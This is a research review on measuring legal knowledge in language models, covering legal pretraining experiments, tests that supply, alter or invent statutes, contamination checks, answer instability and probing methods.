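Models that write their answers can show recall more directly. In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Mistral-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens of mostly English-language law. They tested the resulting model, SaulLM, on a version of LegalBench with simpler prompts. After fine-tuning on general instructions, SaulLM averaged 0.59, against 0.55 for the best instruction-tuned version of Mistral. Adding legal instructions raised its average to 0.61. This final model scored higher than Mistral on recalling rules but lower on reaching conclusions, which Colombo and colleagues attribute to conclusions requiring more deduction.

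This comparison is less controlled than Zheng and colleagues' because the two models also had different instruction training. SaulLM's continued pretraining also included question-and-answer data, which its developers suspect accounts for much of the base model's strength.

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested the instruction-tuned versions of both models on its dataset LexFact, which has 8,920 questions about cases and legislation, such as who wrote a majority opinion or where a law applies. Each prompt included five worked examples, and in one condition it also told the model to answer "I don't know" if it couldn't answer correctly. The paper measured precision, the share of given answers that were correct, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly.

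| | Mistral | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|
| With "I don't know" allowed: declined | 5.8% | 39.8% |
| With "I don't know" allowed: precision | 63.0% | 81.2% |
| With "I don't know" allowed: recall | 59.4% | 48.9% |
| Without that instruction: precision | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Without that instruction: recall | 59.5% | 62.9% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that legal pretraining substantially improves factual accuracy, from 63% to 81%. But most of that gain comes from SaulLM abstaining more often. Out of 100 questions, SaulLM answered about 60 and got 49 right, while Mistral answered about 94 and got 59 right. Mistral gave more correct answers, but also about three times as many wrong ones. When neither model was instructed to abstain, SaulLM's lead in precision (the share of given answers that are correct) fell from 18 points to 3.

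SaulLM's abstentions were still useful. If its other answers stayed the same in both conditions, it would have got about 35% of the questions it declined right, against 81% of those it answered. Legal training may have made it better at recognizing which facts it had stored, which matters a great deal to a lawyer. Instruction training could also have done this, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The 3-point gap is the better estimate of the difference in how much law the models had stored.

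These figures also depend on how answers were marked. They count an answer as right if it contains the correct name. When El Hamdani and colleagues accepted only the exact name, Mistral's precision fell to 8.1%, mostly because it explained its answers, and SaulLM's fell to 35.6%. That fourfold gap exaggerates the difference in what the two models knew.

The same developers scaled up the training for two larger models, using a corpus of more than 500 billion legal tokens (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024, *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*). Both models beat the general Mixtral models they started from on the simplified LegalBench. The developers note that most of the text came from public sources that Mixtral had probably already been trained on. Experiments like this compare models trained on some legal text with models trained on more, and part of the effect they measure comes from repeating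 text.

### The same amount of training, on law or on everything

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, made a better-controlled comparison with four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They started with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages collected in 2022 and used a classifier to pick out the legal pages, which came to 8.4 billion tokens. For each model size, they continued pretraining one copy on the legal pages and another on the whole collection. Every copy trained on the same number of tokens, so the legal copies went through the legal pages seven times and the general copies went through the whole collection once.

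The test was 478 questions from the 2023 and 2024 Brazilian bar exams, which are newer than the web pages. The measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which for a single question is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct letter. A model certain of the right answer scores 1, and one that divides its probability evenly among four options scores 4, so lower is better.

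The legal copy did better than the general copy at all four sizes. Malaquias Junior and colleagues considered whether this was because their classifier had picked out better-written pages. Better writing should have helped the legal copies on other subjects too, but the general copies did better on recent Portuguese-language exams in other fields, so the legal content probably caused the gain on the bar exam. Larger models needed less legal text. The 14-billion-parameter model reached its best score after about one and a half passes through the legal pages, and the smallest after four.

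The result has two weaknesses. The researchers chose each copy's best checkpoint by its score on the bar exam itself, which makes every copy look somewhat better than it is. A few confident mistakes can also greatly raise average perplexity, because a question on which p is 0.001 scores 1,000. Some of the improvement could therefore come from fewer extreme errors, with little change in how many questions the model gets right.

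A Taiwanese experiment that measured accuracy found a much smaller gain. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on about 107 billion tokens. Just over half was Taiwanese law, and most of the rest was German law, which has influenced Taiwan's. On 662 bar exam questions with four options, the starting model scored 24.9%. The version trained on the added text scored 25.4% or 28.6%, depending on how the researchers fine-tuned it. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no added legal text, scored 38.8%.

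Guessing would score 25%, and the starting model and its legal versions scored at or barely above that, so their scores can't show whether the added text taught the model any law. Another model that Chen and colleagues trained lost accuracy after fine-tuning on legal tasks. They suspect the fine-tuning damaged the test-taking skills the model had gained from Meta's extensive post-training.

Continued pretraining can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers therefore often mix general text into the legal text. General web and code text made up about 2% of SaulLM-7B's training mix, but general text made up 80% of the 200 gigabytes added to the Chinese legal model described in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026). Two models that have both had "legal pretraining" may therefore have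 been trained on very different mixes of text.

More training on the same text does not always add knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked general factual knowledge during continued pretraining and found that early gains often reversed within a few passes over the text, even as the models kept getting better at predicting it. This weakens one argument for SaulLM-7B, that it predicted new court decisions and contracts better than Mistral did, because a model could improve at predicting legal prose while losing legal facts.

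Added legal text also can't make up for a weak starting model. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that older models specialised in Chinese law score below most newer general models at predicting the applicable article and the criminal charge. The newer models may have stored more law because of their scale, or they may reason better about the facts of a case.

### Taking a subject out

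Removing legal text from pretraining would show how much of a model's legal knowledge depends on that text. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on law, but researchers have removed text on other subjects, mostly to test whether this keeps models from learning about dangerous ones.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), developers filtered hazardous biology out of models' pretraining text. The filtered models scored lower on a biology test. To check whether unfamiliarity with the test format explained this, the developers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on the format. The filtered one still did much worse, so they concluded that it was most likely ignorant of the subject. The Taiwanese experiment would have benefited from a similar check.

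An experiment that removes legal text from training would need careful interpretation, because a model can learn a good deal about a subject from text on other subjects. Marosi and Antal (2026) show this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models only on games in which no king ever came under attack, then tested them on positions in which one did. Among the moves the rules allowed, these models ranked the move actually played highest in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. However, they also gave a lot of probability to moves that are illegal when the king is under attack.

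They also removed astronomy documents, Chinese documents or Rust code from the training text of small language models, and filtered most of the Rust code out of the training text of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they restored the missing material, the models caught up using far less of it than they would have needed if trained from scratch. In chess, models learned the withheld skill with less than 1% of the training tokens that a new model needed, or 3–8% counting some warm-up steps. Models that had progressed further on everything else needed less of the missing material.

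If law behaves the same way, a model that had never seen a court opinion would still know some law from news, encyclopedias and novels. It might well know that *Brown v. Board of Education* ended legal segregation in schools, but it would probably not know which section of the Canadian Criminal Code governs bail reviews. A strong general model could also learn a lot of law from a small amount of legal text late in training. Small differences in what developers add after the main pretraining run could therefore lead to large differences in legal knowledge between model families that began with similar knowledge.

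*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that the age, filtering and sources of pretraining text all changed how models behaved, and that fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

### When the knowledge appears

A less expensive method requires no new training. Some developers publish checkpoints saved throughout a model's training, and a researcher can test each one with the same questions. If a base model starts to complete the diversity statute with "$75,000" halfway through pretraining, it can't have learned the figure from instruction training, which comes later.

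Most of this work uses OLMo, a family of open models whose training text is public. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on facts about places and people. Fairly early in training, the model already had the right name among its top candidates but had yet to rank it first. A test that accepts only the top answer would therefore date the learning too late, and mean reciprocal rank would be a better measure. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked facts in 12 languages and sampled early checkpoints most densely because preliminary tests had shown the largest changes there.

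*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses the design that would best suit law. It tracks facts across 105 checkpoints of an OLMo model, covering the main pretraining run, the later stages of base-model training and three stages of post-training. It tests each fact with several kinds of task to see whether the fact appears in all of them at the same time. A legal version could measure separately when a model first completes a statute correctly and when it first answers a question about it correctly.

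None of these studies tested models on law. The Pythia models would be a natural place to start, because their developers trained them on the Pile, which includes court opinions, and published checkpoints for models of many sizes. The largest has only 12 billion parameters, so the questions would have to cover well-known law, such as the amount in controversy or the articles of the European Convention, for the models to answer enough of them correctly.

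## Tests that supply, alter or invent the law

Retraining a model to test the effect of legal text takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. Changing the prompt takes far less computing power and works on any model. A researcher can supply the relevant law, alter it, or invent a law, and measure how the model's score changes.

### Supplying the law

If a model's score rises when the prompt states a rule, the model probably didn't know the rule or couldn't retrieve it. If the score doesn't change, the explanation depends on how high it is. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 95% with and without the rule evidently knew it already, while one that scores 55% both ways can't apply the rule even when the prompt states it.

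Guha and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-3.5 on several LegalBench tasks that involve deciding the outcome of a short set of facts. One only named the rule, for example by asking whether the facts gave rise to diversity jurisdiction, and the other described what the rule requires. They suspected that a general model might need the description because legal terms are rarer in pretraining text than everyday words such as "sports".

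The description helped considerably on some tasks, including two on diversity jurisdiction, one on classifying trademarks, and one on whether a contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code or judge-made law. On the others it made little difference or lowered the score. Guha and colleagues suggest that the tasks that improved may involve the rules that pretraining text covers least, and that some facts may have been too hard for GPT-3.5 with any prompt. The second explanation has some support, since models' written explanations of diversity problems sometimes treated $50,000 as more than $75,000, an error that stating the rule would not correct. The first is harder to check because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training text. A description can also lead a model to use a rule that it has stored but would not otherwise have applied.

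Blair-Stanek and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3, using 100 yes/no cases from SARA, a set of tax problems based on nine sections of the US tax code. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Prompt | Statute included | Statute left out |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71% | 38% |
| Question, then "Let's think step by step" | 65% | 49% |
| Four similar solved cases | 48% | 53% |
| Four similar solved cases, then "Let's think step by step" | 60% | 48% |
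| Ten solved cases with written reasoning | 57% | 57% |

The 33-point gain in the top row overstates how much the statute helped. The starting score of 38% is worse than guessing, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 20 points. When the prompt included solved cases, the statute sometimes added nothing. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

GPT-3's reasoning explains some of the confusion. Without the statute, it placed a taxpayer's brothers and sisters in section 152(d)(2)(A) instead of (B), so it had learned roughly what the section covers but not which subparagraph covers siblings. Even when given the statute, it put a stepmother under the subparagraph for fathers and mothers.

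For the Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark, Oh and colleagues took 283 five-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 Korean bar exams, collected the precedents that expert solutions cite, and tested more than 30 models with and without those precedents. Guessing would score 20%, and the pass mark for people is 68.7%.

| Model | From memory | With the precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1% | 89.3% |
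| GPT-5 | 53.9% | 84.2% |
| A.X 4.0 | 49.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 41.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.2% | 64.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 22.0% | 30.6% |

From memory, GPT-4o beat GPT-OSS 120B by 14 points, but the two tied when given the precedents. This is what one would expect if GPT-4o had stored more Korean case law and GPT-OSS, which reasons at length, made better use of the text it received. A.X 4.0, a model trained specifically for Korean, led Qwen3 235B Instruct by 8 points from memory but trailed it by 3 with the precedents. The two versions of Qwen3 235B scored almost the same from memory, although only one reasons at length, so extended reasoning did little to make up for missing knowledge on this test.

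The gains in the table also depend on general ability. Phi-4-mini gained the least from the precedents, less than 9 points, because it couldn't use them, and its gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro widened from 44 points to 59. A small gain is therefore not reliable evidence that a model already knew the precedents.

Oh and colleagues call the benchmark "knowledge-independent", which slightly overstates its independence from legal knowledge. They supply precedents, so a question that also depends on an article of a code may still require the model to recall that article. The precedents come from solutions to the same questions, and some may restate the right option nearly word for word, which would let a model find the answer by matching text, without much reasoning. Several models also received shortened precedents because the full ones were too long for them to process.

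The benchmark's 169 essay questions depend less on recall. A.X 4.0 trailed Qwen3 235B Instruct on them even from memory, by 34.7% to 38.9%, so its lead on the multiple-choice questions didn't carry over. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest essay score, 74.9%, with the precedents supplied. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the essays, though its marks correlated at about 0.8 with those of human experts.

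### Inventing the law

A model given a real statute may still rely on memory, because the statute may have been in its training data. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore wrote new statutes, each a short chain of definitions numbered in the style of the US Code, with nonsense words for the terms. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly", defined in subsection (b), or any "parkinse", defined in subsection (c), and a "portle" is a kind of parkinse. Asked whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but answered yes. The correct answer is no, because Alexis falls under subsection (c).

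On the simplest statutes, with two levels of definitions and two alternatives at each level, GPT-3 got 78% right. With four alternatives at each level, it got 69%. Even these scores overstate its ability, because it tended to answer yes. The correct answer was no for half the questions, and across 9,000 runs with nonsense words GPT-3 wrongly answered yes to about half of those, while it almost never answered no when the correct answer was yes. GPT-3 did about equally well when the same definitions were written as numbered sentences, so the statutes' numbering style was not the obstacle.

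Then Blair-Stanek and colleagues put two solved questions about the same statute in the prompt, and accuracy on the simplest statutes rose from 78% to 100%. On statutes with three levels and three alternatives, it reached only 81%. So GPT-3 could follow a short chain of definitions, but it seems not to have understood from the question alone what it means for a subsection to "apply" to someone. Wording mattered about as much as logic. Accuracy fell from 77% to 52% when the question asked whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" the subsection instead of whether the subsection was applicable to Alexis.

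These results date from early 2023 and come from a model that is long obsolete, so they don't describe current systems. The test design is still useful. No model can have stored an invented rule about portles, so differences in score on invented statutes reflect general ability and ease with the format. Those scores give a baseline for closed-book scores on real law, though an imperfect one, because real legal words carry meaning that helps a reader. Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 reasoned worse the further a problem moved from what it knew about the world.

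Researchers still use invented words to stop models from answering reasoning tests from memory. *DERELAB* (2026), a test outside law, generates these words with a statistical model of letter sequences and removes any that are real English. Its rules have exceptions to exceptions, in which a general category has a property that a narrower one loses and a still narrower one regains. Tax statutes have a similar structure, so invented law written this way would be a more realistic test than plain chains of definitions.

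### Has the model seen the question?

Invented law also deals with contamination, which afflicts every published test of real law sooner or later. The most direct check is to search the training text for the test's questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for doing this across very large corpora, and the researchers who used it found four ways in which test items get into training text:

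- the test's makers took the items from the internet in the first place
- another test or an online quiz copied them
- a blog or paper printed one as an example
- the item happened to match some unrelated page

Most of the contaminated items they found appeared with their answers. Legal tests are exposed to all four routes. CaseHOLD consists of passages from public court opinions, and the BusinessMart problem is a printed example.

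Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can search the training text of GPT-5 or Gemini, so researchers prompt the models instead. In a crude early attempt, Blair-Stanek and colleagues showed 20 cases from SARA to GPT-3 and asked where they came from. It never named SARA and most often answered with the website of the US tax authority. A model can learn a text without learning its source, so this did little to rule out that GPT-3 had seen SARA in training.

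Kordjamshidi and colleagues improved on this with their quiz, in which a model has to pick an original SARA problem out from paraphrases. To correct for position bias, they first gave each model paraphrases only, then put the original in a position that the model tends to avoid. If the model picks that position with probability pₑ when no original is there, and with probability pₒ when the original is, the contamination estimate is

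κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A model that chooses a position 10% of the time by habit, and 70% of the time when that position holds the original, scores 0.67. But a model might prefer the original because a person's wording reads more naturally than a machine's rewording, so the estimates may be too high.

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, looked for memorisation by changing the test. Arvin tested eight models from the Llama 3.2, Amazon Nova and GPT-4o families on CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions, in which a model chooses a cited case's missing holding from five options. The models were scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five answer letters and averages the results. Scores rose with model size in all three families. With no legal fine-tuning and no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored highest at 0.744, and Nova Pro scored 0.720.

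Those scores might have come from recognising famous cases. So Arvin had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, replace every case name with a plausible false one and change the volume, page, year and court in every citation, with instructions to leave the legal reasoning alone. This changed about a tenth of the text in the typical passage. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and the model gave the same answer as before to 88% of the questions.

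Arvin's result makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o was looking up holdings by case name, because the false names would have led it to the wrong holding or to none, and its score would have fallen sharply. GPT-4o may still have remembered the holdings themselves, since the five options kept their wording and the correct one is what a judge actually wrote at that point in the opinion. The rest of the passage also stayed mostly intact, so a model that had memorised the opinion could fill in the blank from the words around it. Arvin says the test is not conclusive.

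The 12% of answers that changed come to about 640 questions, but the score fell by the equivalent of only about 85, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Language models also change some answers after harmless edits. Without a comparison that keeps the names and slightly changes the wording, it is unclear how much of the 12% the false names caused. Rewording the five holdings, or using opinions published after the model's knowledge cutoff, would better test whether GPT-4o remembers the text.

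### Altering the rule

Unlike changing a name, changing the rule changes the right answer, so a model that answers from memory will be wrong.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed figures in the tax rules supplied with SARA's problems, and recalculated the answers with a program that encodes the same rules. The prompt included the altered rules. The models had to judge whether a statement about someone's tax was true in one set of problems, and calculate the exact tax in another. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

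| Model | True or false, real rules | True or false, altered rules | Exact tax, real rules | Exact tax, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 85 | 70 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 84 | 49 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 81 | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 10 | 20 |

The true-or-false results are consistent with contamination having inflated the original scores, since the strong models fell by 11 to 15 points and the two models with the lowest contamination estimates didn't fall at all. But the exact-tax results suggest otherwise. Altering the rules changes the tax, so a model that relied on remembered tax rates or answers should have got almost none of these problems right. GPT-5 lost only 3 points, so it was clearly reading the altered rules and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4 lost 19 and may have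 relied more on memory.

The strong models' true-or-false scores are also suspiciously similar. All fell between 83 and 85, even though the contamination estimate was 47% for GPT-5.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores can level off like this when some of the altered problems have wrong official answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that models scored much higher, often 95 or more, when they only translated the facts into code and a program applied the rules. But that program used the same coded rules that had produced the official answers, so it would agree with those answers even where the code didn't match the altered text. The researchers checked the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. Having a tax lawyer review the problems that every strong model missed would settle how much of the drop is due to memory.

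In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) tested models on both real and invented rules. American states often answer the same legal question differently. A majority rule, which most states follow, should be common in training text. A minority rule, which only a few states follow, should be rarer, and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted should be rarest. The tests covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, which restrict where an employee may work after leaving a job. For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 simple sets of facts on which the choice of rule changes the outcome. The prompt stated a rule and asked the model to apply it.

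Models did best on majority rules, then hypothetical rules, and worst on minority rules. A model that simply applies the rule in the prompt should instead do equally well on all three. If familiarity is what helps, models should do better on minority rules than on hypothetical ones.

Doyle and Tucker attribute the poor scores on minority rules to interference. A model that has read the majority rule many times tends to give the majority answer even when the prompt states a different rule. If they are right, the poor scores are evidence that the model has learned the majority rule, since a rule it had never learned couldn't interfere.

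This explanation is incomplete, because a hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule, so models should have trouble applying it too. One guess is that models have more trouble with a minority rule because textbooks and court opinions usually mention it next to the majority rule, often to say that most states reject it, so the wording of one makes the other a likely continuation. An invented rule has no such pairing in the text. The hypothetical rules may also have been easier to apply. Testing the same rules with nonsense terms in place of the legal ones would help to check this.

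The sample is also small, with 8 to 12 sets of facts per area, so one changed answer moves a model's score in an area by 8 to 13 points. The number of states that follow a rule is also a rough measure of how often the rule appears in print. For example, California is in a small minority of states that refuse to enforce nearly all noncompete agreements, but lawyers have written a great deal about its rule.

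Chess allows a similar test in which errors are easier to measure. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 200 positions under standard rules and under a variant in which captures blow up the neighbouring pieces. They chose positions where the best standard move is a blunder in the variant. On average, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the variant rules, and more reasoning effort narrowed the gap.

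### Old law and new law

The largest test of this kind uses a real change in the law. China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law, the Property Law and several other statutes in 2021, but the older statutes still govern most disputes about earlier events. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named.

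All nine models scored above 0.70 on the cases under the Code and below 0.25 on the cases under older law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of their errors came from citing the Code where an older statute applied.

Ignorance of the old law doesn't seem to be the main reason. Given the text of a provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the Code or its predecessor 88–100% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions on the transition rules. General ability doesn't explain the results either, since scores on three general reasoning tests had rank correlations below 0.2 with accuracy on the old-law cases. A simple hint about which law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on those cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's from 0.24 to 0.42 at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose only from about 0.02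 to about 0.1.

Huang and colleagues' knowledge check was easier than their main task, since it is easier to recognise a provision's source from two options than to recall it. But the effect of the hints suggests that the models had much of the knowledge they needed and didn't use it. This resembles the interference that Doyle and Tucker describe, except that here the newer rule interferes with the older one, even though the older statutes had decades longer to accumulate in judgments and commentary. Post-training may be partly responsible, because people who ask a chatbot about the law usually want the law now in force.

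A model that applies the majority rule in a minority state relies too little on the prompt, but a model can also rely on it too much. Molfetta and colleagues test for this second mistake with legal passages rewritten to mislead. The rewriting may shift an effective date, narrow who a provision covers or change how two precedents relate, but it never states the wrong answer outright. When a test changes the law, either mistake can lower the score, and only the wrong answers show which one the model made.

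### Do the name test and the rule test conflict?

Arvin's result, which looks reassuring, is compatible with Doyle and Tucker's, which looks worrying. Arvin changed the names but not the law, so a model with good general knowledge of American doctrine could still use it to pick the right holding. Doyle and Tucker changed the law, so that knowledge became a handicap whenever the prompt stated a minority rule. GPT-4o could have had no memory of cases by name and still strongly favored the rules that most courts repeat.

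Neither study shows how much of a good score comes from reading the prompt and how much from remembering the law. CaseHOLD passages usually contain enough context to make one option the natural fit, so the high scores Arvin reports could come mostly from reading. Doyle and Tucker put the rule in the prompt, and their models still did worse with some rules than others. This is better evidence that memory affects the answer, though it comes from far fewer questions.

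One experiment could change the names in a CaseHOLD passage, as Arvin did, and also edit the court's reasoning so that a different one of the five holdings fits. A model that relies on the passage would switch to the new answer, while one that relies on its memory of the opinion, or of the doctrine behind it, would stay with the old one.

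## Testing for legal knowledge that a model holds but does not state

The models that Huang and colleagues tested usually applied the wrong version of Chinese civil law, although they could nearly always identify which version a provision came from. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model does not know the law. The wording of a question, the answer format or a refusal can hide what a model knows, so its score on one set of open questions is only a lower bound on its knowledge.

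A model can give different answers even to identical prompts. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned 500 split decisions of the federal appeals courts into short questions about which party should win. Three models answered each question 20 times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. Judges had disagreed about all of these cases, so answers would probably vary less on settled questions.

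Rewording adds more variation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of words, which courts consult when they interpret statutes. It asked each question in nine versions, and none of its models answered consistently across them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates "latent" capability, which shows in at least one wording, from "reliable" capability, which shows in all of them. Latent capability is closer to what a model has stored, but on multiple-choice questions it also counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options will get at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time.

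The answer format can change which of two models from the same family scores higher. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% and the 4-billion one 93.2%, partly because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 responses contained neither word. When the models could answer only YES or NO, the larger one scored 94.3% and the smaller one 92.3%.

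Refusals hide knowledge too, as when SaulLM, the model with added legal training, declined some factual questions that it would probably have got right.

### Legal terms in two formats

*Do Language Models Learn about Legal Entity Types during Pretraining?* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2023) tested models on Canadian refugee decisions in which annotators had marked 14 types of item, from places and dates to statutes and findings on a claimant's credibility. The models had to choose each item's type from a list of 151 terms that included synonyms.

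A cloze test covered five BERT-type models, including RoBERTa and LexLM. For "The appellant has spent the last two years in [blank]", the right answer was a location. The prompt for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was instead a question that named the item, such as "What entity type is Nice?" The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Type of item | RoBERTa and DeBERTa (general) | CaseLawBERT | PoL-BERT | LexLM | Llama 2 |
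|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, dates, nationalities | 11.6 | 8.5 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| General legal terms | 18.0 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| Refugee law | 10.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 13.0 |

Llama 2 averaged 30.9, and the BERT-type models averaged 14.5. Llama 2 was given a different prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the gap. Llama 2 also had the easier task, because its question named the item that the cloze test hid.

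The BERT-type models' scores are very weak evidence of what the models knew, because they correspond to about 8% right answers, and picking types at random would average 7%. LexLM came last of the five, though it had scored almost twice as high as CaseLawBERT and PoL-BERT on LegalLAMA's cloze tasks. Those tasks require models to supply the missing words, as they do in training, whereas Barale and colleagues asked for the type of the missing words.

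Many of Llama 2's errors did not clearly show ignorance. In a sample of 135 errors, a third were answers that were not on the permitted list, as when the model classified "female claimant" as "female claimant" instead of "gender". Another 26% broke the required format, as when the model called a removal order "a type of judicial decision". Only 22% were unrelated to the item.

### Memorised but out of reach

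Better prompts may not help if a model has learned a text without learning to use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them about the other half.

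When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text but answered almost no questions correctly. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. Accuracy rose greatly when the training text included several versions of each biography, with different phrasing or sentence order. Probing suggested that models trained on varied text tied each fact to the person's name. Models trained on a single version seemed to spread the fact across the words of the biography, so the name in a question was not enough to retrieve it.

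Allen-Zhu and Li did not test law, but statutes plausibly have the same problem because every copy of a statute repeats the same wording. A model might complete the text of § 1332(a), the diversity jurisdiction statute, word for word but be unable to say how much money must be in dispute. In practice, this rule is probably not affected, because thousands of opinions and textbooks paraphrase it. The problem would be worst for provisions that nobody discusses.

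Two of the paper's other findings suggest that the effect may be weaker in practice. Varied text about some people helped models answer questions about people with only one biography, so text about widely discussed statutes might help models answer questions about obscure ones. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6% on people whose questions the model had not seen, and real pretraining text contains plenty of questions and answers.

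*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in commercial models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but top models failed to recall 25–33% without extended reasoning. Models built for extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

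The definitions widen this gap somewhat, because storage requires only one success in two tasks while knowledge requires four out of four. A passage can also help a model guess. Still, the gap was much larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but without extended reasoning it recalled only 63% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. If law behaves the same way, a strong model that can't describe a little-cited case may still have stored it. However, most district court opinions are probably more obscure than anything on Wikipedia, so real gaps in storage may be more common in law.

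Rewording made no significant difference in any of Calderon and colleagues' 104 comparisons, which suggests that changes to individual answers can average out over a large test. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74.0% when the question reversed that order. A legal test should therefore ask both what *Hertz* decided and which case decided where a company has its principal place of business.

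### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. To find out whether a model holds the sums of money in federal statutes, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Write pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as "Diversity jurisdiction requires more than $75,000 in dispute" and the same sentence with $60,000.
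2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer at the last token.
3. Train the classifier on the statements about some of the statutes. A common choice calculates the probability that a statement is true as σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself does not change.
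4. Test the classifier on statements about other statutes.

Splitting the data by statute matters because, if statements about § 1332 appeared in both training and testing, the probe could learn the figure in the statute from the researcher's labels. Researchers usually report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

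A high AUC needs controls, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a probe to label names, dates and similar items from the activations of GPT-2, a small early model. The probe got 87.8% right, but only 29.8% after they reset GPT-2's parameters to random values. Always choosing the most common label would have got 15.9%. So the probe learned a little from the random network, but most of its accuracy depended on what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining.

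Another control replaces the real labels with random ones. Li and colleagues gave every distinct word a random part of speech, and their probe still got 48.8% right, compared with 89.6% for the real parts of speech. The random labels can't reflect anything GPT-2 had learned, so the probe must have memorised them. It got only 35.8% of them right with the untrained network, which means that training the network also makes memorising easier. In the test on statutes, random labels should give an AUC of about 0.5, and a higher result would point to a leak between the training and test statements.

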